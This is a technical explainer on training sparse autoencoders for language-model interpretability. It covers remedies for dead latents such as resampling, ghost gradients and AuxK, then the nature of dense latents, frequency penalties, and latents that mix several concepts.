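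A reset latent can make the reconstruction worse at first. Suppose the living latents' encoder rows have length 1 and the drawn input has length $L$. The new latent takes the value $0.2L$ on that input and adds a vector of length $0.2L$ to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction fell short by $rL$ in this direction, the squared error there changes from $r^2L^2$ to $(r-0.2)^2L^2$, which is smaller only if $r > 0.1$. The latent also fires on similar inputs that the SAE may already have reconstructed well, and several new latents can fire on the same input and overshoot together. The loss therefore tends to jump after resampling, until training adjusts the new weights. With an encoder row of full length, each latent would add five times as much and the jump would be far larger.

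Neel Nanda used a simpler form of resampling in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), which trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. Every 120 million tokens, he gave fresh random weights to each latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. At the end of training, no latent was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were in a comparable cluster that fired very rarely. Nanda suspected that the simpler reset might explain the difference, though the two SAEs were also trained on different models.

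The rare latents were of little use. With all of them deleted, the SAE still preserved 91% of the language model's performance, down from 92%. Nanda found them uninterpretable, while six of the first eight ordinary latents he looked at seemed to have a clear meaning. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. After about 13 resets, their firing frequencies drifted above the threshold, so later resets left them unchanged. A latent that fires once in 20,000 tokens fires about 500 times in 10 million, so the usual test for dead latents would have missed them all.

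### Ghost gradients

Resampling acts only a few times during training. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, a loss term that acts at every step on latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens. For these latents the method replaces ReLU with the exponential function, which has a positive slope everywhere, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still has a gradient. Let $e = x-\hat{x}$ be the SAE's reconstruction error and $D$ the set of dead latents. The ghost output $r$ and its loss are

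$$r=\sum_{i\in D}\exp(z_i)\,d_i, \qquad L_{\text{ghost}}=\lVert e-c\,r\rVert^2, \qquad c=\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{2\lVert r\rVert}$$

The factor $c$ makes the ghost output half as long as the error. A second factor makes the ghost loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats both factors as constants, so no gradient flows through them.

Leaving out the second factor, the gradient on a dead latent's pre-activation is

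$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z_i}=-2c\,\exp(z_i)\;d_i\cdot(e-c\,r)$$

A latent therefore moves towards firing if its direction matches the part of the error that the ghost output does not yet reconstruct. Because of the exponential, a latent with a pre-activation of $-1$ receives about 55 times as much gradient as an equally well-matched one at $-5$.

Jermyn and Templeton expected the term to raise the pre-activations because the ghost output is shorter than the error. But summing the formula over all dead latents gives $-\lVert e\rVert^2(\cos\theta-\tfrac12)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the ghost output and the error, so the pre-activations rise on balance only when $\theta$ is below 60 degrees. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly 90 degrees apart, so the decoder directions probably have to turn towards the error before most of the latents can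 recover.

In the first experiments, few or no latents were dead at the end of training, and the SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of living latents. The method roughly doubled the computation, which Jermyn and Templeton considered worthwhile for very large SAEs, where more than half of the latents could be dead even with resampling. In that case, an SAE half the size with no dead latents has at least as many living ones and takes about the same computation to train.

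Ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, dead or not. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that their benefit did not come only from reviving dead latents.

By April, Anthropic had stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients. Under a new training setup, fewer than 1% of latents were dead over 10 million samples, and neither method had lowered the loss further. The new setup initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and raised the sparsity penalty from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. It also let the decoder vectors vary in length and included that length in the penalty. The team had not tested every change separately.

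Raising the penalty gradually plausibly explains the low death rate, because it gives latents time to find a useful direction before the penalty pushes them towards zero. Other experiments fit this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in ReLU SAEs as long as the penalty rose gradually. Gao and colleagues also raised the penalty gradually instead of resampling when they trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-4, and their ReLU SAEs generally had few dead latents. This evidence is indirect, because several other settings also differed from the original recipe in each case.

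The Anthropic team scaled its April setup to several million latents without problems, but 64.7% of latents were dead in the 34-million-latent SAE that Templeton and colleagues published in May.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues developed AuxK for TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty to raise gradually. The method marks a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. On each token it takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512, and trains them to rebuild the main model's error:

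$$\hat{e}=\sum_{i\in A} z_i\,d_i, \qquad L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected dead latents and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. The selected latents train like a second, smaller SAE that uses the same encoder but learns to reconstruct the main model's error. AuxK reuses the main model's pre-activations, so it adds only about 10% to the compute. It applies a ReLU after selecting the latents, so it cannot help those whose pre-activations are kept below zero by a large activation mean.

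Without remedies, up to 90% of latents died in a 2-million-latent dictionary for GPT-2. With AuxK and a matched initialization, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. The difference can't be credited to AuxK alone, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and the initialization also helped. In tests on the GPT-2 dictionary, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to AuxK and the initialization together. With either one, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell.

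The matched initialization points each encoder row along the latent's decoder direction. The encoder gradient from the previous section may explain why this helps. When a latent fires, the update raises its pre-activation if $d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$ is positive and lowers it if negative. If the encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, the sign is initially random. If they match, the latent fires on inputs that contain its decoder direction, so the sign is usually positive unless other latents already reconstruct that part of the input.

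Even with only 7% of its latents dead, the largest dictionary had about 1.1 million dead latents, and AuxK trains only a few of them on each token. If it trained 512 per token, as it did for GPT-2, each dead latent would learn on average from about one token in 2,200, or 60 tokens per batch of 131,072. The number trained per token was probably higher for GPT-4, because Gao and colleagues set it to about half the length of the model's activation vectors. Once a latent fires in the main model, AuxK stops training it for the next 10 million tokens. A latent could therefore fire once in every 10 million tokens, or 4,000 times over the 40 billion training tokens, and never count as dead. But Gao and colleagues did not find a separate cluster of very rare latents like the one in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, so there is no sign that AuxK merely moved large numbers of latents to just above the threshold.

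### Latents that remain almost dead

*SynthSAEBench* shows that some latents fail to recover even with AuxK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more latents that never fired on a million artificial samples at an L0 of 15 than at higher values. This was especially true in Matryoshka SAEs, but also held in BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the largest activations across a whole batch instead of token by token. These latents still fire occasionally, but far less often than the window requires.

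Such latents cannot represent very rare concepts here, as they might in ordinary text, because even the rarest concept in the artificial data appears about 500 times in a million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs settle into poor local minima, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement although better solutions exist. AuxK may instead keep reviving the latents while training keeps killing them, as Simon and colleagues found in some of their experiments. Following individual latents through training would distinguish the two explanations.

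Matryoshka SAEs have an additional problem. In this benchmark, the smaller parts that must reconstruct the input by themselves are the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the small error that the full dictionary leaves. But a dead latent among the first 128 is needed for the much larger error of those 128. The researchers therefore gave each nested part its own loss:

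$$L_{\text{aux},m}=s_m\,\lVert (x-\hat{x}_m)-\hat{e}_m\rVert^2, \qquad s_m=\min\!\left(\frac{|D_m|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\,1\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $D_m$ is the set of dead latents in this prefix that are not in the next smaller one, and $\hat{e}_m$ is their reconstruction of the error. The loss treats the error as a constant, so it cannot directly change the living latents.

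The factor $s_m$ reduces the loss when few latents are dead, whereas the ghost loss has the same total size for one dead latent as for ten thousand. In this benchmark $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 384, so the loss for the first part has at most a third of its full weight, even if all 128 of its latents are dead. The new loss reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, most clearly at low L0, but some latents still died.

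Methods with a fixed threshold for dead latents don't help very rare latents that fall just above it. Ayonrinde's aux_zipf loss addresses this by also training latents that still fire, but less often than expected.

### Missed concepts or leftover noise

Reviving a latent does not determine what it will represent. The reconstruction error that AuxK and ghost gradients use as a target may contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, but it also contains noise and small inaccuracies in concepts that the dictionary already has.

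Training may favour correcting small, common inaccuracies over learning rare missing concepts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a missing concept occurs on one token in 100,000 and leaves an error of length 5. A latent for it would lower the average squared error by $25/100{,}000=0.00025$. Suppose the latent for commas also points slightly the wrong way, leaving an error of length 0.2 on one token in 20. A second comma latent that corrects this would lower the average by $0.04/20=0.002$, eight times as much. AuxK trains many latents at once, so it could produce both, but the squared error gives more weight to the commas. Gao and colleagues also divide the auxiliary loss by the size of the error on each token, which gives rare tokens with large errors even less weight.

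Resampling has a different bias because it copies a whole input, which usually contains many concepts. The new latent's starting direction combines those concepts, and later training has to separate them. Neither method determines a latent's final role, because once the latent fires in the main model, it learns from the ordinary loss like any other.

A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries gives an idea of how much of the error additional latents could remove. For $n$ latents of which $k$ are active, it predicts a reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, of

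$$\exp(-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(-1.32-0.085\ln k)$$

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With a million latents and $k=32$, the first term is about 0.16 and the second about 0.20, so more than half of the error would remain however many latents the dictionary had. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of this remaining error may be unstructured noise. But the second term falls as $k$ rises, so some of it may come from concepts that are present but don't fit among the 32 active latents. In either case, AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct a good deal of error that they could not remove from the main reconstruction at the same $k$.

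Matching Pursuit SAEs provide some evidence that fitting leftover error can produce useless latents. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the error left by those already chosen. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the true concepts into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, these SAEs' reconstructions improved but their latents matched the true concepts less well. The researchers conclude that the SAEs were exploiting accidental overlap between concepts. The comparison with AuxK is loose, because Matching Pursuit fits leftover error whenever it encodes an input, while AuxK does so only to train dead latents.

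The Matryoshka experiment gives more support for reviving latents, since the new auxiliary loss improved the average match with the true concepts. One measure was the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest concept, averaged over all latents. A dead latent detects nothing and scores zero, so almost any successful detection by a revived latent raises the average. For example, if 10% of latents are dead and the others average 0.88, the overall average is 0.79. The improvement could also have come from other latents, whose training changes once the revived ones take over part of the reconstruction.

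None of the experiments described here scores revived latents separately from those that never died. *SynthSAEBench* would suit this comparison because its true concepts are known. Researchers could record which latents the auxiliary loss revived, then check whether each matches a true concept and whether another latent already represents the same one. In a real language model, they would have to compare revived latents with others that fire about as often, since rare latents may be easier or harder to explain whether or not they had ever died.

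### Fewer dead latents, lower error and clearer concepts

A dictionary can have no dead latents and reconstruct its inputs perfectly without being interpretable. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It can reconstruct every possible vector by assigning each one its own latent, but these latents reveal no structure in the data.

These goals also diverge in their own SAEs, though less. The ReLU SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than the TopK SAEs at the same L0. The researchers also explained latents with simple word patterns and tested the patterns on new text. The patterns matched over 1.5 times as large a share of the firings for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false alarms. Dead latents cannot account for either difference, because the ReLU SAEs had about as few as the TopK SAEs,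 or fewer.

The five types of SAE in *SynthSAEBench* also rank differently on the three goals. The reconstruction and concept-match ratings below come from a variant of the benchmark with a deeper concept hierarchy. The pattern was similar in the main benchmark.

| SAE | Dead latents | Reconstruction | Match with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | None | Best | Poor |
| ReLU with gradual penalty | No problem | Poor | Poor |
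| JumpReLU | Few | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| BatchTopK | More at low L0 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | Most at low L0 | Poor | Best |

The two SAE types with the fewest dead latents matched the true concepts poorly, and the type with the most matched them best, because the differences between architectures are larger than the effect of dead latents. Reviving some dead latents still improved the Matryoshka SAEs, so the ranking does not show that dead latents are beneficial.

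*Explanations that Transfer* (November 2026) tests AuxK in medical search. The study trains SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings and searches for documents by comparing the active latents of a query with those of each document. It trains every configuration three times.

| Active latents | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 | 38 |
| 128 | 1,296 | 184 |

The figure of 38 is an average with a 95% interval of ±116, so the number of dead latents varied considerably between runs. AuxK still revived most of them.

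Search did not improve. The researchers scored it with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On the medical collection used for training, the scores with and without AuxK were about equal. They also tested five other collections at both sparsity levels. Seven of these ten comparisons showed no clear difference, and in the other three the SAE with AuxK did worse:

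| Collection | Active latents | Score without AuxK | Score with AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Sciences | 64 | 39.57 | 33.12 |
| NFCorpus | 128 | 35.19 | 33.08 |
| MIRIAD | 128 | 79.07 | 76.78 |

With ten independent comparisons at the 95% level, chance alone would produce at least one clear difference about 40% of the time. Three in the same direction would be unlikely, so these differences probably reflect a real loss. AuxK may not be the only cause, because the researchers chose the other training settings by search performance, and those settings could differ between the SAEs being compared.

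One possible explanation is that AuxK makes the dictionary effectively larger. With 64 active latents, it raised the number of living latents from about 6,500 to 9,200. In the study, sparse SAEs with larger dictionaries generally did no better at search than those with smaller ones, and sometimes did worse on collections outside the training data. The revived latents may have learned details of the training collection that did not help elsewhere.

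Those details could still be interpretable, but *Explanations that Transfer* reports interpretability scores only for SAEs trained without AuxK. In those tests, a language model read a description of a latent and predicted which texts would activate it. For the Gemini SAE with 128 active latents, the predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.49 on the training collection. The same test on the SAE with AuxK would show whether the roughly 1,100 additional living latents have recognizable meanings.

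## Latents that fire on much of the text

Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens. A latent is called dense if it fires on more than a chosen share of tokens, here 10%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same threshold for most of its analysis. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 64, the average firing frequency is 0.4%, so a dense latent fires at least 25 times as often as the average.

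Dense latents are few, but they take up much of the sparsity budget. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to the L0, the average number of latents active per token. If the L0 is 64, a hundred latents that each fire on 20% of tokens account for 20 of those 64. Researchers also find dense latents hard to explain from the tokens they fire on. Some have therefore tried to get rid of these latents, suspecting that they result from errors in training.

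### Four explanations

A dense latent might represent a concept that is common in text. It might also represent a quantity that has a value on every token, such as the distance from the start of the sentence. Latents cannot take negative values, so an SAE needs two of them for a quantity $c$ that varies in both directions along $d$:

$$c\,d=\max(c,0)\,d+\max(-c,0)\,(-d)$$

If $c$ is positive as often as it is negative, each of the two latents fires on half of all tokens.

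The SAE may instead be imitating principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions of greatest variance, regardless of what they mean. Finally, dense latents might come from the training method rather than from anything in the language model. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Frequent concept | People can recognize the concept from the tokens on which the latent fires |
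| Direction always in use | Latents form opposing pairs and return when researchers retrain the SAE |
| Principal-component-like solution | Latents lie along the directions of greatest variance, and their number grows with $k$ |
| Training artifact | Latents differ between training runs, and better training removes them at little cost |

The explanations can overlap, since a quantity that is always in use may also account for much of the variance. A large activation mean can also keep some latents active on every token, but mean-centring removes that cause.

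### Opposing pairs

Sun and colleagues mainly studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used the SAEs with 16,384 latents on the 2-billion-parameter model. For each latent $i$, with encoder row $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, they computed an antipodality score:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

A latent's score is close to 1 when another latent has nearly the opposite encoder row and decoder direction. Two almost identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 and GPT-2 showed the same trend.

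Gao and colleagues had already noticed pairs of opposing latents among the densest ones in GPT-2 small, but they suspected that these resulted from a failure of optimization. The less dense latent in each pair looked uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it cancels spurious activations of the other.

Two latents can cancel only if they fire on the same token, whereas the two halves of a signed quantity should fire on different tokens. If two encoder rows are exactly opposite and there are no biases, the pre-activations are $z$ and $-z$, which cannot both be positive. Gao and colleagues reported only that the decoder directions are opposite. The finding that the encoder rows are also nearly opposite therefore favours the signed-quantity explanation. Counting the tokens on which both latents fire would settle the question for any particular pair.

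### Retraining without the dense subspace

To test whether dense latents come from the training method, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed this subspace from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on the remainder. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

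Almost no dense latents appeared in the SAE trained without the dense subspace, while the comparison SAE had many. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents; their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

This experiment rules out an artifact that would arise on any data, but it is weaker evidence about what the dense subspace contains. Dense latents probably account for more variance than the comparison latents, so removing their subspace also removes more variance. If SAEs produce dense latents because they handle high-variance directions badly, those latents would disappear here too. A comparison subspace with the same variance would help separate the two possibilities.

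### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B with automatic tests.

| Kind | What the latents track | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Layer 5, latent 4341: strongest at the beginnings of sentences |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this particular text | Layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009: casino facts against the search for a buyer in one text, healthcare against a press conference in another |
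| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | Layer 25, latents 13748 and 14325: together they follow the model's uncertainty about the next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Layer 25, latent 15287: of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Layer 2, latent 15089: fires on words that carry much of the meaning |
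| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | An opposing pair that reconstructs most of this direction |

Meaningful-word latents are the clearest case of a frequent concept, though the match is loose. Whether a token is a meaningful word predicts whether the latent fires, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Position latents fit the idea of a direction that is always in use. One position latent that tracks paragraphs did not respond when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries rather than the newline character.

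The nullspace latents show why a latent can look meaningless and still have a function. They write mostly to directions that have almost no effect when the model's last matrix computes scores for the next token. Just before that matrix, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length. Adding a large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks everything else, which makes the scores more even and the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the example pair, the model's uncertainty fell. When they froze the rescaling factor, the effect was much smaller, as expected if the latents act through normalization.

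Context-binding latents seem to have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues let the model continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent of a pair. A second language model judged whether the continuation resembled the passages where that latent had fired earlier in the same text. For pairs that passed the test, over three-quarters of the changes in topic went the intended way. For latents 7541 and 2009, the judge found 4% of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, but 71% when the passages came from other texts. The researchers suggest that the direction works like a register that holds the current topic, though they could not rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to describe.

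Alphabet latents show how arbitrary the 10% threshold can be. In layer 25, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, but only 21 were dense. Latent 15287, for the letter R, fires on 16% of tokens, while a latent for words beginning with "br" fires on 0.6%. Both are the same kind of latent, but the second fires less often because fewer words begin with "br".

### Changes across layers and the unexplained majority

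Different kinds of dense latents appear at different depths. Latents for parts of speech and for positions in sentences and paragraphs are common in early layers, topic latents appear in the middle, and latents that control the output appear at the end. The share of latents that are dense occasionally rises briefly in layers 0 to 4, stays stable from layer 5 to layer 23, and increases in the last two layers.

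Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned in each layer by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ strongly from both. Each layer has a separately trained SAE, so this consistency between neighbouring layers would be surprising if each SAE had produced its dense latents by accident.

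The six kinds cover less than half of all dense latents. Coverage is better in layer 25, where nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. The cutoffs for the tests are also somewhat arbitrary, and a few latents pass more than one test.

Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Others may mix quantities that the model represents separately. Suppose two quantities lie along directions $a$ and $b$. If each is rarely present, an SAE with latents along $a$ and $b$ needs one active latent on most tokens where either quantity occurs, while an SAE with latents along $a+b$ and $a-b$ needs two. Sparsity therefore favours $a$ and $b$. But if both quantities are present on every token, either SAE needs two active latents, so sparsity favours neither. An SAE can then span the right subspace with latents that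 each combine the two quantities. Position latents may be an example, since those that track sentences and those that track paragraphs are hard to tell apart.

### Many dense latents at large k

Gao and colleagues found a different problem when they let many latents fire at once. An SAE could learn the $k$ directions of greatest variance. It would need two opposing latents per direction, so $k$ of the $2k$ latents would be active on any token and each would fire about half the time. At $k=32$ this works poorly because 32 fixed directions leave out too much. But GPT-2 small's vectors have only 768 entries, so 512 directions cover two-thirds of the dimensions, and 768 would reconstruct the vectors completely.

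Gao and colleagues detected such solutions by measuring the average firing frequency of the 768 densest latents and dividing it by L0. SAEs with many dense latents began to appear at about $k=256$ and were clearly present at $k=512$. This is partly because a larger $k$ activates a larger share of the dictionary on each token. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the average firing frequency is 12.5% at $k=256$ and 25% at $k=512$, so dense latents are unavoidable. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average at $k=512$ would be only 1.6%.

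At $k=512$, several signs of quality worsened. The latents looked noticeably less interpretable to the researchers, and single latents were worse at detecting known concepts. Removing one latent affected more than a few next-token predictions, and adding latents to the dictionary improved reconstruction much less. But on one automatic measure, explanations based on word patterns scored well for dictionaries of 2,048 latents at $k=512$, because a pattern that matches almost anything correctly predicts a latent that fires almost everywhere.

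This is consistent with the finding that dense latents can be meaningful. In layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents, about 20% of the layer's dense latents, so roughly 105 of its 16,384 latents are dense. In GPT-2 small, a few dense latents recur however the SAE is trained. The two densest always track position. One fires more towards the end of the context, on about 40% of tokens, and the other more towards the beginning, on about 35%. A third responds most strongly to the first token, and a fourth to repetitive text such as lists of dates.

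A small group of dense latents therefore seems to reflect quantities that the model uses, while a much larger group appears when $k$ is a substantial fraction of the vector length. In GPT-2 small, $k=256$ is a third of that length, which would correspond to $k=768$ in Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues found that changing L0 in layer 12 did not add many latents along the first principal component, but they tested only that component and may not have reached such high values of L0.

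### Penalizing high firing frequencies

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to train JumpReLU SAEs with almost no dense latents. The usual JumpReLU penalty is proportional to L0, the sum of the firing frequencies $p_i$. It is the same for one latent that fires on half of all tokens as for 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. The researchers therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to a constant factor, the penalty becomes

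$$\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the squared term starts to dominate. With $p_0$ at 10%, the penalty changes as follows.

| Latents | L0 penalty | With the squared term |
|---|---|---|
| One firing on 0.1% of tokens | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| One firing on 50% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Five firing on 10% each | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The penalty hardly affects rare latents, which is why Smith and colleagues kept the linear term. For a fixed average frequency, a penalty on the squared frequencies alone is lowest when all latents fire equally often, and it removed very rare latents as well as dense ones.

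They tested the method with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Dense latents largely disappeared, and the rest of the frequency distribution barely changed. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK SAEs.

The effect on interpretability depends on how the scores are averaged. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. The plain average over latents showed no clear pattern, with the new SAEs doing slightly worse if anything. Smith and colleagues preferred to weight each latent by its firing frequency, since someone looking at the latents active on a typical token will mostly see the frequent ones. If 990 latents fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while 10 fire on 50% and score 0.1, the plain average is 0.89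 and the weighted average is 0.23.

On the weighted measure, the new SAEs tended to beat ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, but Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. Gated SAEs use separate weights to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. The new SAEs also became more interpretable as L0 rose past a certain point, and the researchers could not explain why.

The experiment does not show what happened to the information the dense latents had carried. Because reconstruction suffered little, most of it probably moved to other latents. Smith and colleagues worried that the penalty merely splits a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The table shows that the penalty rewards such splitting. Dividing one latent that fires on half of all tokens into five cuts its penalty by two-thirds, even if all five write the same direction.

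Splitting alone would not improve the weighted score, though. Five latents that each fire on 10% of tokens have the same total weight as one that fires on 50%, so if their scores were equally low, the average would stay the same. The new latents must have scored higher than the original, or other latents must have replaced some of its activity. But the new latents could score higher without matching anything in the model. A reader of the progress update objected that splitting a direction the model uses as a whole could raise scores while making the description less accurate, and the researchers agreed that this was plausible.

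A low reconstruction error can also hide a loss of information. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. This probably doesn't seriously affect Smith and colleagues' result, because in the original Gemma Scope SAEs, also trained on Gemma 2, the error outside the first component is close to the total error.

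*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted the approach for its next public collection. The main penalty keeps the number of active latents near a target, and a secondary one penalizes latents that fire often. An aggressive version of the secondary penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all models in the collection use a frequency penalty. These SAEs may therefore spread position information over several latents that fire less often than the position latents of Gemma 2, even if the newer language models represent position in the same way.

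### From "fires often" to "is a defect"

The case for removing dense latents rests on four premises:

1. Real concepts are rare, so a latent that represents one fires rarely.
2. A latent that fires often must therefore mix unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain.
3. A latent that people cannot explain tells them nothing about how the model works.
4. Dense latents come from the way researchers train SAEs, so better training can remove them without loss.

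Many real concepts are rare, but the theory behind SAEs does not require all of them to be. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored important concepts even when these were present most of the time. A language model has to track its position in the sentence at every token, because that position affects whether a full stop should come next. An SAE that represents this information faithfully will have latents that fire often.

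The evidence is divided on whether frequent latents mix unrelated things. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity they tested. McDougall and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma 3, though they describe the difference as slight. But these are averages, and some frequent latents scored well. The tests also rely on a short description of the texts on which a latent fires, which suits a yes-or-no concept better than a continuous quantity. A latent with a low score may therefore represent one thing that is hard to describe in this way.

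**Unexplained latents can still be useful.** Neither the tokens on which nullspace latents fire nor those they promote reveal their purpose. Sun and colleagues found that purpose by removing latents and measuring the model's uncertainty. Some nullspace latents changed the uncertainty far more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, although others had almost no effect. The many dense latents that remain unexplained could include both useful and useless ones, and a penalty on firing frequency suppresses both.

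**Better training can remove dense latents without loss.** SAEs produce artifacts along directions of high variance, but these artifacts are not always dense. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starts on ten language models. Each SAE had 38 to 106 latents partly aligned with the first principal component, and almost none of them reappeared in another run. In Llama-3.1-8B, these latents fired almost only on the first token of a text, so a frequency penalty would miss them. In Gemma 2 2B, however, two latents lay almost entirely along the component and appeared in every run, which is consistent with the opposing pair that Sun and colleagues found. The number of latents that an SAE devotes to a high-variance direction also depends on what it has to reconstruct. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents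 clustered around one such direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the language model's later computation had two.

These artifacts can be remedied without limiting how often a latent may fire. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component from the vectors before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the most influential latents had been less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, the share of the 50 most influential latents that reappeared in another run rose from between 4% and 40% to between 73% and over 99%. The error on the rest of the vector fell in every model tested, by up to 34%.

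## Latents that carry several concepts

A latent is crowded if it carries several concepts at once, however often it fires, so penalizing frequent firing does not limit crowding. Crowding can affect the encoder, so that the latent fires on unrelated inputs. It can also affect the decoder, so that the latent adds several concepts to the reconstruction whenever it fires. People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, but these texts don't show what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

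*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes such a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 1085 fires only on variants of the word "short", but its decoder also writes "starts with S", so the latent is both rarely active and crowded. The table compares it with two of the alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues found, which seem to be clean.

| | One concept | Several concepts |
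|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | Next word begins with "br": fires on 0.6% of tokens | Latent 1085: writes "short" and "starts with S" |
| **Frequent** | Next word begins with R: fires on 16% of tokens | A latent for a common concept in an SAE with too low an L0 |

### Too few active latents

If a token contains more concepts than the SAE can represent with its active latents, the remaining concepts add to the reconstruction error. An active latent can reduce this error if its decoder direction also includes a small component of a concept that often occurs with its own.

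Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this with five artificial concepts whose directions were at right angles. Each concept was present on 40% of inputs, so the average input contained two. One concept, A, tended to occur with each of the other four. With five latents and an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four concepts each gained a component of A, but no component of one another. When A tended to be absent on inputs where the others were present, these latents gained a negative component of A instead. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

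A larger model had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts, and the latents for common concepts were affected most. At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed concepts, but many were still correct.

Training produces the mixed solution because that solution has a lower reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at equal L0, and here that comparison would have ranked the wrong dictionary higher.

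In a language model nobody knows how many concepts a token contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs no labels:

1. Subtract the shared bias from each activation vector in a batch of $b$ tokens.
2. Take the dot product of every resulting vector with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all the products from high to low and read off the value at position $n\cdot b$, with $n$ well above the expected L0 (about half the number of latents worked well).

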